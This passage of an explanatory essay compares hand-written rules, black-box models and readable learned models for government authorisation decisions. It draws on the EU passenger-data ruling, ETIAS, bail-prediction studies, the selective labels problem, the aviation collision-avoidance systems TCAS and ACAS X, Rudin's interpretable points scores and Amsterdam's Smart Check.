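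In paragraph 195, the Court reasoned that the opacity of an AI program might make it impossible to understand why the program had matched a passenger to a profile. The passenger would then be unable to tell whether the match was discriminatory or whether it was worth going to court, and could lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court therefore treated a match as something a passenger must be able to challenge, even though it only leads to further examination and a person has to check it individually.

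The Court did not require governments to publish the criteria. Evelien Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), explains that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, but need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure. If the passenger goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the rest of the evidence. Brouwer asks how passengers can judge their chances of proving discrimination without having seen the criteria.

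Legal scholars disagree about whether the ruling permits a model that stops learning before deployment. Brouwer describes a ban that covers the development of the criteria and their weights, which would leave little room for any learned model. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, thinks the Court excluded only self-learning algorithms that can change their criteria without human involvement and those too opaque to allow an effective remedy. He warns that security agencies could avoid the ban by choosing a kind of AI it doesn't cover. Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous, but reads it as allowing learned criteria under very strict conditions.

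On the narrower reading, an office can satisfy paragraph 194 by freezing the model and having people review it before use. This does not address paragraph 195, because a 500-tree ensemble is just as hard to understand after training stops. A short decision tree that an official has read and approved therefore has a much better chance of complying with the ruling than a frozen black box. A frozen model also goes out of date as behaviour changes.

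The argument in paragraph 194 depends on a word in one directive, but the argument about opacity could apply much more widely, because the Charter right binds national authorities whenever they carry out EU law.

### The screening rules for ETIAS

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel permit, is an obvious place to apply the ruling. The secret indicators in its screening rules would cover security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks. The Frontex unit that sets them would check any match before passing it to a national office, which would assess the risk and decide on the application.

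Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that the ETIAS regulation meets the Court's standards in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court wanted clear and precise rules for the people who check matches, while the regulation mostly just tells national offices to assess the risk. Staff there may not know how Frontex's screening rules work. A refused traveller would learn which category of data had counted against her, and the standard refusal form has a box for further comments, but the law doesn't specify how much an official must write in it.

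The regulation also bars risk indicators based on ethnicity, race or religious belief, but, as Brouwer points out, other data can reveal the same characteristics. Musco Eklund, writing on Verfassungsblog, suggests that the screening rules show how automation can produce "a new form of arbitrariness". It is unclear whether Frontex would use machine learning to set the indicators, but they would still be secret even if officials wrote every one by hand. Anyone who defends written rules because people can check them therefore has to object to ETIAS too.

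Nobody has yet had a chance to challenge an ETIAS refusal, because the system has not launched. In July 2026, *EU delays ETIAS 'visa' system, again* (Klurman, 2026) reported a delay until 2027, with no specific date. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed the indefinite postponement in August to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the EU's biometric register of border crossings. In mid-October there was still no launch date, and the application portal had not opened (Corry, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, 2026).

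### What a computer can prove about coded rules

Hand-written rules can also be checked by mathematical proof. Joosten and Montoya García (2024) argue in *Le Nozze di Giustizia* that public bodies should use *formal methods* when software affects civil rights. These are techniques for proving how a program behaves on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

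Think of each rule in the invented office as a condition and a result. A checker can then try to prove that:

- the rules are *complete*, so that every possible file meets the condition of at least one rule;
- they are *free of conflict*, so that no file meets the conditions of two rules with different results;
- the program *conforms* to the statute, so that for every file it gives the same result as a version of the statute written in logical notation.

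For example, the office's rule on spinal injections has two exceptions. Under exception A, the software approves a patient without requiring physiotherapy if her legs are getting weaker and she has had three months of pain and a scan. Under exception B, it flags a patient who has had back surgery and has no specialist's opinion. The checker searches for a file that meets both exceptions, and finds a patient with weakening legs, four months of pain, a scan, earlier surgery and no specialist's opinion. The office then has to decide which exception takes priority.

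The office decides to limit exception A to patients who have not had surgery. This removes the conflict, and the rules are still complete because the software flags every file that no other rule covers. But the software also flags a patient with weak legs and earlier surgery who has a specialist's opinion and has done two weeks of physiotherapy. The office meant to excuse her from physiotherapy, and she has supplied the opinion it wanted. Only the conformity check, which compares the program with what the law requires, would catch this error.

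For numbers such as weeks of physiotherapy, all that matters is whether they reach a threshold, so the checker can treat them as yes-or-no conditions. Twenty conditions have about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 60 conditions there are more than 10^18, too many to check one by one, so the checker has to rule out large groups at once. That often works, but Joosten and Montoya García warn that some problems that are simple in principle would need more time and memory than the visible universe could supply.

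A proof takes the facts as given. Consider a traffic rule written as (P ∧ Q) → R: if you drive in an industrial area (P) and it is raining (Q), your speed must not exceed 35 kilometres an hour (R). A GPS device can establish whether you are in an industrial area and a sensor can measure your speed, but somebody has to decide whether a heavy mist counts as rain. Similarly, no proof can show that a patient did the physiotherapy recorded in her file.

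A proof also cannot show that the logical version of the statute is right, because a person has to write it. If that person forgets the food stamp exceptions, a program that also omits them will pass the conformity check. Formal methods therefore move Citron's problem from the code to the translation of the statute into logic, where lawyers may find it easier to spot. Joosten and Montoya García add that the proof itself, the software that checks it and the machines that run the program may all contain errors.

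They say that formal methods are available only for rule-based systems, apart from a few tentative attempts for neural networks. They also admit, in a footnote, that they know of no theory showing that rules must allow more control. The contrast is weaker still for rules derived by machine learning. Once analysts have written a decision tree as if-then rules, a checker can test those rules for gaps and conflicts like any others, and check that they never breach a statutory limit. But the tree was derived from past decisions, so no legal text specifies what most of its branches should be.

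### Hidden policy choices and unusual cases

Critics reply that hand-written rules hide policy choices too. According to Johnson and Zhang, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, officials writing rules for a welfare programme typically start with a vague idea of who deserves help, choose facts that seem relevant, turn numbers such as income into categories, and seldom test whether the result serves the original purpose. Interest groups may also get a category they favour, such as veterans, added to the rules. By this account, the six-week minimum could be as poorly founded as the points score's penalty for small clinics.

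Supporters of written rules should accept most of this. Their best answer is that a published minimum gives people something definite to question. A doctor can ask why the office chose six weeks, a researcher can compare patients who did four weeks with patients who did eight, and a minister can change the number. Wang and colleagues note that officials can test written rules, although proper tests are slow and expensive. This answer doesn't help when an office keeps its rules secret, and publishing rules doesn't make the people who write them any fairer. Gerards warns that profiles drawn from officers' experience can be as stigmatising as those an algorithm finds.

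The other common complaint is that rules ignore individual circumstances. Automation can make this worse by influencing which rules officials adopt. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Lawyers also object when officials *fetter* their discretion by binding themselves to a fixed rule where the law requires them to consider each case. Joosten and Montoya García conclude that software should have no discretion.

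An office can reduce the harm by letting its rules approve requests but never refuse them, and by allowing reviewers to depart from a rule if they give written reasons. If the patient who is one week short has a scan that shows something urgent, a reviewer could then approve her request. But reviewers would have more work and patients would wait longer. In the worked case, the hand-written rules flag 17,250 requests a year but only 5,000 fail the legal test, so the rules delay at least 12,250 requests for treatment to which the patient is entitled.

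## The case for judging learned models by their results

Delays like these are the main reason some lawyers and economists would let an office use a learned model that nobody can read. They think the office should count the mistakes each system makes and choose the one that makes fewer. Suppose the hand-written rules flag 3,000 of the 5,000 requests that fail the legal test, along with 14,250 that pass it, while the 500-tree ensemble flags 4,000 that fail and only 4,750 that pass. Suppose also that reviewers catch every failing request they see, but mistakenly refuse one in ten of the passing requests they see.

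| Result per year | Hand-written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualifying patients who wait for a reviewer | 14,250 | 4,750 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,425 | 475 |

On these numbers, switching to the model would spare 950 patients a wrongful refusal each year. A published rule would have helped some of them to appeal, but most would surely rather have had the treatment. However, the 475 patients still wrongly refused may not be the same people the rule would have refused, and they would find it harder to appeal without a published rule to cite.

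### Human officers are opaque too

An officer can write down a reason for a refusal, but nobody can inspect the thinking behind the decision, and the officer may have chosen the reason afterwards. Two officers may also disagree about the same file, as the Dutch officials who awarded student grants must often have done.

An office can test software in ways that it cannot test people. To find out whether the ensemble penalises small clinics, analysts could take 10,000 past requests from small clinics, change only the clinic size, and run them again. If 600 requests switch from a flag to an approval, clinic size made the difference in 6% of the requests tested. An officer asked the same question about his own decisions could only guess, and retesting him would be less reliable because he might recognise the files.

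The test is limited because the model may pick up clinic size indirectly, for example from the patient's postcode, and because the result doesn't show whether small clinics deserve the extra scrutiny. But it can reveal a pattern that no officer would admit to or even know about.

### The reasons that administrative law requires

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) argues that American administrative law does not require a readable formula. The paper distinguishes *fishbowl transparency*, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from *reasoned transparency*, which requires the government to explain why it acted. A contractor's secret code is a problem of fishbowl transparency, and an agency can deal with it by writing a better contract, however complicated the software is. Black-box models raise a harder problem for reasoned transparency. Coglianese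 and Lehr isolate it by imagining an agency that publishes everything, including its code and training data, and still can't put into words how the model reaches its results. They conclude that this inability would almost certainly not stop a federal agency from using the model, even to replace human decisions.

They reach this conclusion by asking what each legal test demands:

- Under *substantive due process*, a government action needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The agency would have to disclose which outcome the model predicts and its *objective function*, the mathematical goal that training pursues, such as making as few wrong predictions as possible.
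- *Procedural due process* applies to decisions about individuals. The agency would also have to show the person the data it holds on her, report how often the model is wrong on test cases, and provide evidence that the software ran correctly.
- Under *arbitrary and capricious review*, a court asks whether the agency made a clear error of judgment. The agency would have to justify the model's goal and the trade-offs in its design, and show that the model achieves that goal.

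The patient who wants a spinal injection would therefore learn that the office had recorded five weeks of physiotherapy, and could correct the figure if it was wrong. She would also learn the model's error rate. The office would not have to tell her whether a sixth week would have changed the result, although Coglianese and Lehr expect new technical methods to make such explanations easier.

Coglianese and Lehr compare a learned model to a thermometer. A food inspector who penalises a shop for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate and that he used it properly, but he does not have to explain how it works. They see little reason for courts to insist on looking inside a model, since courts do not look inside officials' minds either.

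The main example is *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a 2011 case about beluga whales. A federal agency had listed the whales of Cook Inlet as endangered after a statistical model predicted a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it relied on one of 31 possible models. The court upheld the listing without examining the model's inner workings. It based its decision on the agency's extensive testing, a review by independent scientists and the lack of a better method.

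Courts have been less uniform in cases where software scores people, who, unlike whales, can have a right to a hearing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a secret risk score at sentencing, partly because the defendant could check the facts behind it. But a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers take their school district to trial over secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal, because the teachers had no way to verify the scores.

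Citron feared that the way US courts weigh costs against benefits would work against claimants. Coglianese and Lehr expect it to favour machine learning, because a good model reduces both errors and costs. They also think agencies will have little trouble proving accuracy, since accuracy is the reason for using machine learning. But this assumes what the agency is supposed to prove, and a visa office has no independent way to check whether a refused visitor would have gone home.

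The argument also concerns American law. An error rate would not answer the objection to opacity in the EU ruling on air passengers.

### The evidence from bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a model can beat officials. After an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The researchers used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In the main analysis, they trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

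In one simulation, using the model to choose whom to jail reduced crime (the paper's shorthand for such misbehaviour) by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

Judges had already jailed some of the people the model would release, so nobody knew how those people would have behaved. The researchers partly got around this by using the fact that chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw. An example with invented numbers shows how that helps:

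1. Two judges each receive 1,000 defendants. Because chance decides who sees which judge, the two groups are alike on average.
2. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 90 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 fail to appear.
3. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the model pick the 100 riskiest to jail as well. They know how all 900 behaved.
4. If 40 of those 100 failed to appear, the model would have released 800 people with 50 failures, compared with 72 for the strict judge.

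This comparison requires no guesses about people in jail, but it tests only the model's choice of additional people to detain. It can't show what the 100 defendants jailed even by the lenient judge would have done if released. The headline figures involve releasing some people like them, so those figures depend partly on estimates from released defendants with similar records. The figures also come from a simulation, and a real court might not follow the model's advice.

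*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when judges in one bail system overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have. This counts against the common assumption that experienced officials see something important that the data leave out, although a minority of the judges apparently did.

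### Why refused cases are hard to score

Computer scientists call the gap in the bail data the *selective labels problem*. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, people's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Authorisation systems have the same problem whenever the outcome of interest can occur only after an approval.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for visitor visas. Officers refuse 200 and approve 800, of whom 40 (5%) overstay. A new model would approve the same 800 and 100 of the people the officers refused. If none of those 100 overstayed, the model's overstay rate would be 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. If all of them did, it would be 140 out of 900, or 15.6%. The records are consistent with both rates, so they can't show whether the model is slightly better than the officers or about three times as bad.

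Analysts can narrow this range by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded facts. If 8% of those approved applicants overstayed, the best guess is 48 out of 900, or 5.3%. But an officer may have refused someone because a bank letter looked forged, and the database may not record that suspicion. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when officials know more than is recorded in the data, researchers can in general determine only a range for how much a model would improve on the officials' decisions. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the recorded facts account for who was approved, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

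The second assumption fails when officers are consistent. If they refuse everyone who has no job and has never travelled, the data contain no approved applicants like them. This is one reason the usual statistical corrections often fail even when the data include everything the officers saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' judgement as the label where they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this idea in simulations with outcomes missing as they are at a child maltreatment hotline, where the agency sees an outcome only if a worker screens the case in. The method performed best except when its assumption failed. Using expert agreement this way would be dangerous where experts agree because they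 share a prejudice.

Researchers cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing credit models on approved borrowers systematically misstated how accurate and fair the models were across all applicants.

The gap also distorts what an office learns from experience. The office can see its mistake when a visitor overstays, but it rarely learns that it wrongly refused someone unless she appeals. If it corrects only the errors it can see, it will tend to become stricter. Approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse would give the cleanest evidence, but a minister might find this hard to defend if one of them did something terrible. The bail study's method doesn't help much once software decides everything, because the same software handles every case and there are no lenient and strict decision-makers to compare.

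### Copying officers instead of applying the law

Every past file has a decision, so an office can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by training the model to predict what officers decided, as Canada did. But if the model is tested against past decisions, it will score better for copying the officers' bad habits.

Reviewers who distrust small clinics might refuse 30 of 100 requests from them, even though all 100 meet the legal test. A model scored on its agreement with those decisions would get 100% for refusing the same 30 and 70% for correctly approving all 100. Canada's figure of 99% agreement between officers and its visa software is the same kind of measure, so it doesn't show whether both applied the law correctly or both made the same mistakes.

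The choice of training target matters more here than the bias of past officers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model trained on actual outcomes need not inherit the bias of the people whose decisions produced the data. If reviewers held small clinics to a higher standard, the requests they approved from those clinics may have been unusually strong, and a model trained on how those cases turned out could even favour small clinics. Biased data still produce a biased model if developers train it to predict the human decision, or if they assume a zero outcome for everyone whom officials did not select. A tax agency would make the second mistake if it recorded "no irregularity" for every return it had not audited.

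For some decisions, an office can get much closer to the legal test by asking several experts to apply the written criteria to a random sample of files, including refused ones, without telling them what it decided. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) classes labels assigned this way separately because they don't depend on the earlier decision. A panel can judge whether a request for a spinal injection met the coverage criteria, so the invented office could estimate the error counts in the table above. The experts will disagree about some files, but the office can measure how often.

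A panel can't discover whether a refused visitor would have left Canada on time. It also can't easily tell whether a refused patient needed the injection, if need means that she would have recovered better with it. At most, the office knows how she fared without it. *Ground(less) Truth* treats this as a separate difficulty from selective labels, because the decision itself changes the outcome. Anyone judging a model by its results therefore has to say first which results matter under the law, and then whether anyone can observe them.

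### How aviation replaced written rules

Aircraft collision avoidance is a precedent for replacing readable logic with something that performs better. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its hand-written logic. The software projects both aircraft forward in a straight line to estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both numbers are small, it calculates the effect of the pilot climbing or descending after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Engineers added many rules to deal with inaccurate sensors and unpredictable pilots.

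In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend, into the path of an aircraft whose crew was following TCAS. The software did not reverse its advice to the second crew when the first failed to comply. Engineers later changed the software to handle that case, but *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) still described the logic as difficult to modify.

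The successor, ACAS X, uses a large table of numbers instead of these rules. The designers wrote a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, with a probability for each possibility, and set a penalty for each bad event. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert. One second before the possible collision, the chance of a near-collision is 2% with no alert and 0.5% with a "climb" alert. The expected penalty is 20 points without the alert and 6 with it (5 plus 1), so the table stores "climb" and the number 6. The computer uses that 6 to calculate the best action a second earlier, and continues until it has covered every situation. The real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

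Nobody can read all of such a table, but engineers can plot slices of it. One plot, from a simplified version, surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that when two aircraft were at almost the same height, the best action was sometimes to wait and see which ended up higher. Every entry is computed from the stated model and penalties, not learned by imitating pilots or controllers, so ACAS X is easier to question than a black box trained on past decisions.

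The developers compared the two systems on replays of more than 100,000 real encounters, simulated encounters typical of US airspace, specific procedures such as parallel landings, and deliberately difficult cases. TCAS left 9.0% of the near-collision risk that aircraft would face with no system, while ACAS X left 4.8% and gave 40% fewer alerts overall. But ACAS X gave 38% more alerts on parallel approaches, because the designers had not included that manoeuvre in their model. Later, the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, prepared for the EU's aviation regulator, compared TCAS with a version of ACAS X for large aircraft on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Such results depend on assumptions about sensors and pilots, and can understate how often collisions would happen.

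The hand-written TCAS rules also had to be tested in simulation, because reading them was not enough to find out how safe they were. Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* ran them through more than eight million simulated encounters. Confidence in the newer system, ACAS X, has since grown. After investigating the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that regulators require ACAS X on new aircraft now subject to the TCAS rules, and that airlines retrofit existing ones.

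Regulators could judge ACAS X by its results because physics limits where an aircraft can be in ten seconds, everybody agrees that a collision is bad, and a simulator can produce millions of encounters and score each one. An authorisation office has no comparable model of applicants, who may change their paperwork or plans in response to the system. Its outcomes are also less clear. Doctors may disagree about whether a request meets the criteria, and how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful approval is a political question, although writing an objective function at least forces the office to answer it.

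Simulation is the easiest part to imitate and the easiest to misuse. An office can test a model on old files or a million invented ones, but it can't score the model's decisions until somebody determines the correct ones. The developers of ACAS X discovered the problem with parallel approaches because their tests included them and the simulator could count the unnecessary alerts. If a visa model wrongly refused a group of applicants whom officers had always refused too, comparing its decisions with past ones would show perfect agreement for that group.

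## The case for learned models that people can read

An official who could read such a visa model might catch the mistake that the comparison missed. If one branch of a decision tree sent every farm worker to an officer, the official could ask why without first finding out how many farm workers overstay. Some computer scientists therefore accept letting a machine derive the decision logic from past cases, provided that experts can inspect all of it. Canada's immigration department made this choice when it kept decision trees for visitor visas.

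In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known defence of this view, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that offices should use models that are readable from the start, instead of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. Her objection to the second model is partly logical. If the explanation matched the black box in every case, the office could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong, and if it disagrees with the black box in one case out of ten, the patient can't tell whether hers is that case.

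Rudin also thinks that readable models lead to fewer mistakes in use. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that many US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not include the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and allow for it. The score also uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 5% for a model that uses five facts.

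### Trees, additive models and points scores

A short decision tree is the closest of these models to a hand-written rule. Rudin gives an example from Florida data in the form of a *rule list*, a tree that asks its questions one after another. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or if the person has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

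share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older programs add conditions one at a time without searching for the best overall combination, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do as well.

An *additive model* gives each fact its own contribution and adds them up. In the invented office, the contribution from months of pain might rise steeply until the fourth month and then stay level. An analyst can plot that curve, and a doctor can say whether it makes medical sense. An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can follow bends in the data. In its basic form, such a model can't show that physiotherapy matters only for younger patients,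 because it treats age and physiotherapy separately. Analysts can add a joint contribution for the pair, but this gives people one more thing to read.

A points score, like the earlier one for the spinal injection, is an additive model that a person can work out without a computer.

### Building a points score

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called select-regress-and-round. Suppose a panel of doctors has labelled several thousand of the invented office's past requests as meeting or failing the coverage criteria, and each file contains 40 yes-or-no facts.

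1. *Select.* A program picks the fact that best predicts the label, then the fact that adds most to the first, and stops at five.
2. *Regress.* A logistic regression gives each of the five facts a weight. A weight of 1.4 for physiotherapy means that six weeks of it multiplies the odds of meeting the criteria by e^1.4, or about four, if the other facts stay the same.
3. *Round.* The analyst decides that no fact may count for more than 3 points. The largest weight is 2.1, ignoring its sign, so she multiplies every weight by 3/2.1 and rounds to the nearest whole number.
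4. *Add.* The software adds up the points for each new request.

| Fact in the file | Weight | Rescaled | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan included | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3 | 3 |
| At least six weeks of physiotherapy | 1.4 | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |
| At least three months of pain | 1.1 | 1.57 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier back surgery and no specialist's opinion | −2.1 | −3.00 | −3 | 0 |
| Clinic sent fewer than 50 requests last year | −0.3 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |
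| Total | | | | 5 |

The analyst tests different thresholds on labelled requests that she kept out of the training data, and the office settles on 6. The patient with five weeks of physiotherapy gets a flag, and a sixth week would raise her score to 7. Rounding has removed the penalty for small clinics, but only by luck, since a weight of −0.4 would have taken a point off the patient's score.

Jung and colleagues built a risk score from 165,000 cases of people charged with non-violent offences in a large American city. It uses two facts about each defendant, giving 0 to 8 points for age, with the most for those under 21, and 0 to 10 for past missed court dates. A 24-year-old who has missed one date scores 12, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 8. If judges released everyone below 10.5 without bail, they would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, and the share failing to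 appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

In the study by Jung and colleagues, a random forest using 64 facts did almost no better than a model people can read. The advantage over judges in the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore not enough reason to accept a model that nobody can read. Jung and colleagues had to estimate how some defendants would have behaved if released. To test those estimates, they assumed an unrecorded trait that could triple both the odds of release and the odds of missing court. The estimates typically changed by about one percentage point.

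### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about *structured data*, meaning records with meaningful fields such as age or months of pain, where she says there is often no significant difference in accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but an additive model that Rudin had worked on performed just as well and won a prize.

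Rudin's most quoted comparison is weaker evidence. The three-rule list from Florida has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts may not need a secret score, but it provides little evidence about whether they would gain from a complicated one.

Jung and colleagues ran a broader test on 22 public datasets, with tasks such as approving credit and recognising malignant cells. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Simple scores with at most five facts and weights between −3 and 3 averaged 87%, about the same as ordinary logistic regression on all the facts. Random forests averaged 92%. Jung and colleagues consider this gap smaller than one might have expected,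 but the simple scores put 13 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with 8 for the forests.

They explain the modest loss by treating simplification as random noise added to the scores of a fuller model. Under some assumptions about how the scores are distributed,

AUC after simplifying = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC before) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ compares the variance of the noise with the variance of the scores within each group. If the AUC starts at 92% and γ is 0.5, it falls to about 87%. Even a fairly crude simplification leaves most pairs in the right order, because most positive and negative cases were far apart to begin with.

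Rudin and Jung's team disagree about rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Rudin says it tends to give inaccurate scores, and prefers programs that search directly for the best whole-number weights. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with SLIM, one such program. Both classified 86% of cases correctly on average, although SLIM ran for up to six hours per model and rounding took almost no time. An office without specialists can reasonably start with rounding.

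Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how much readability helps the people affected. Suppose the invented office's points score flags 3,900 of the 5,000 failing requests, along with 5,500 requests that pass the legal test. The 500-tree ensemble flags 4,000 failing requests and 4,750 passing ones. If reviewers still refuse one in ten of the passing requests they see, the score leads to 550 wrongful refusals instead of 475. The score would still leave fewer patients wrongly refused if the published points helped at least 76 more of them win an appeal. However, the 750 extra patients who wait for a reviewer would get no benefit in return for the delay.

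### Many good models and the duty to choose

In computer science, the *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best achievable. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that if the best model is wrong on 10% of cases, an equally accurate one may disagree with it on up to 20%, which happens when the two make their mistakes on entirely different cases.

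Rudin suspects that these sets are often large, and infers that they often contain a readable model. If neural networks, random forests and regressions all perform about equally well, the data probably don't contain enough information to single out one complicated pattern. Her argument gives a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any given task. Finding one may also take a lot of computation and expert time.

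An agency that wants to use a black box should at least have to look for a readable alternative. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. She admits that a strict ban could discourage companies, because they earn money from secret models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that anyone can use.

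A ban would need a definition of "equally well", and a small change in that definition can greatly change how many weights a score needs. Langlade and colleagues trained points scores on the Florida data to predict reoffending. They measured tolerance as a share of the gap between the best score's error rate and that of a model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. A score needed at least 14 weights at a tolerance of 1%, but only five at 20%. A legislator who allowed no loss of accuracy might get a score that few defendants could follow.

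Even an office that uses a black-box model has to take disagreement among good models seriously. If another model of the same accuracy would have approved the patient, the office can't justify flagging her just by citing its model's error rate. It should also be able to explain why it chose that model over the other one.

### Letters, scans and long models

The evidence for readable models comes mostly from data in tables. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out image recognition, where Rudin agrees that deep neural networks brought major gains. Rudin wrote in 2018, before language models could read a doctor's letter well. A points score can't use the sentence "could not tolerate the exercises" until a person or a program has turned it into a table entry.

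Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with examples it has learned, such as the typical head and throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black-box network it was based on. A reader can see which parts matched, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, and that measure is much harder to inspect.

An office could instead use a black-box model to extract facts and a readable model to score them. A language model might read the letter and record "physiotherapy not tolerated: yes", together with the sentence it relied on. The patient could check that entry against the letter and then follow how the points were added up. This works less well for a scan, because she would need a radiologist to check the entry.

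A model can also be too long to read. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, so a tree with 200 conditions is readable only in the sense that an expert could work through it. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes the "reasonable size" of a readable model as ill-defined and dependent on context. An office that promises a readable model should therefore state a size limit and test the model with the people who will have to read it.

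### How a size limit can hurt small groups

Keeping a model short can make it worse for people with unusual circumstances. Under the formula behind the rule list, an extra rule must correct enough errors across the whole dataset to offset the penalty for adding it. If the invented office trains a model on 100,000 requests with λ at 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1,000 decisions. A rule for 600 patients with a rare nerve disease would be left out, even if the model mistakenly flags nearly all of them without it.

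An earlier version of the survey, Ferry and colleagues' *SoK* (2023), reports a mathematical result that supports the same conclusion. It treats a model as a division of all possible applicants into cells, and simplification as merging some of those cells. For any non-trivial merger that ignores group membership, there is a more complicated model that is both more accurate and fairer by standard statistical measures. The result does not show how large these differences are. In experiments that varied the number of facts a model could use, the effect on fairness depended heavily on the data.

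Langlade and colleagues looked for this effect in data on credit-card holders in Taiwan. With up to 15 weights, analysts could find points scores of nearly equal accuracy that predicted default more often for women, and others that predicted it more often for men. With nine weights and the same tolerance for lost accuracy, even the score most favourable to women predicted default slightly more often for women than for men, on average. But each score came from a sample of only 500 people, and the average difference was tiny compared with the variation between samples, so this is weak evidence that using fewer weights forces a disadvantage on women. The study also measured differences in predictions between groups, not accuracy within each group.

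A black box may also do badly on the 600 patients, because it has few examples to learn from. With a readable model, a specialist in the disease can at least notice that no rule mentions it and ask the office to add one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a readable model, Smart Check, with unusual care but later abandoned it. Caseworkers there read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and in some cases visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by several news organisations, the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million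 a year.

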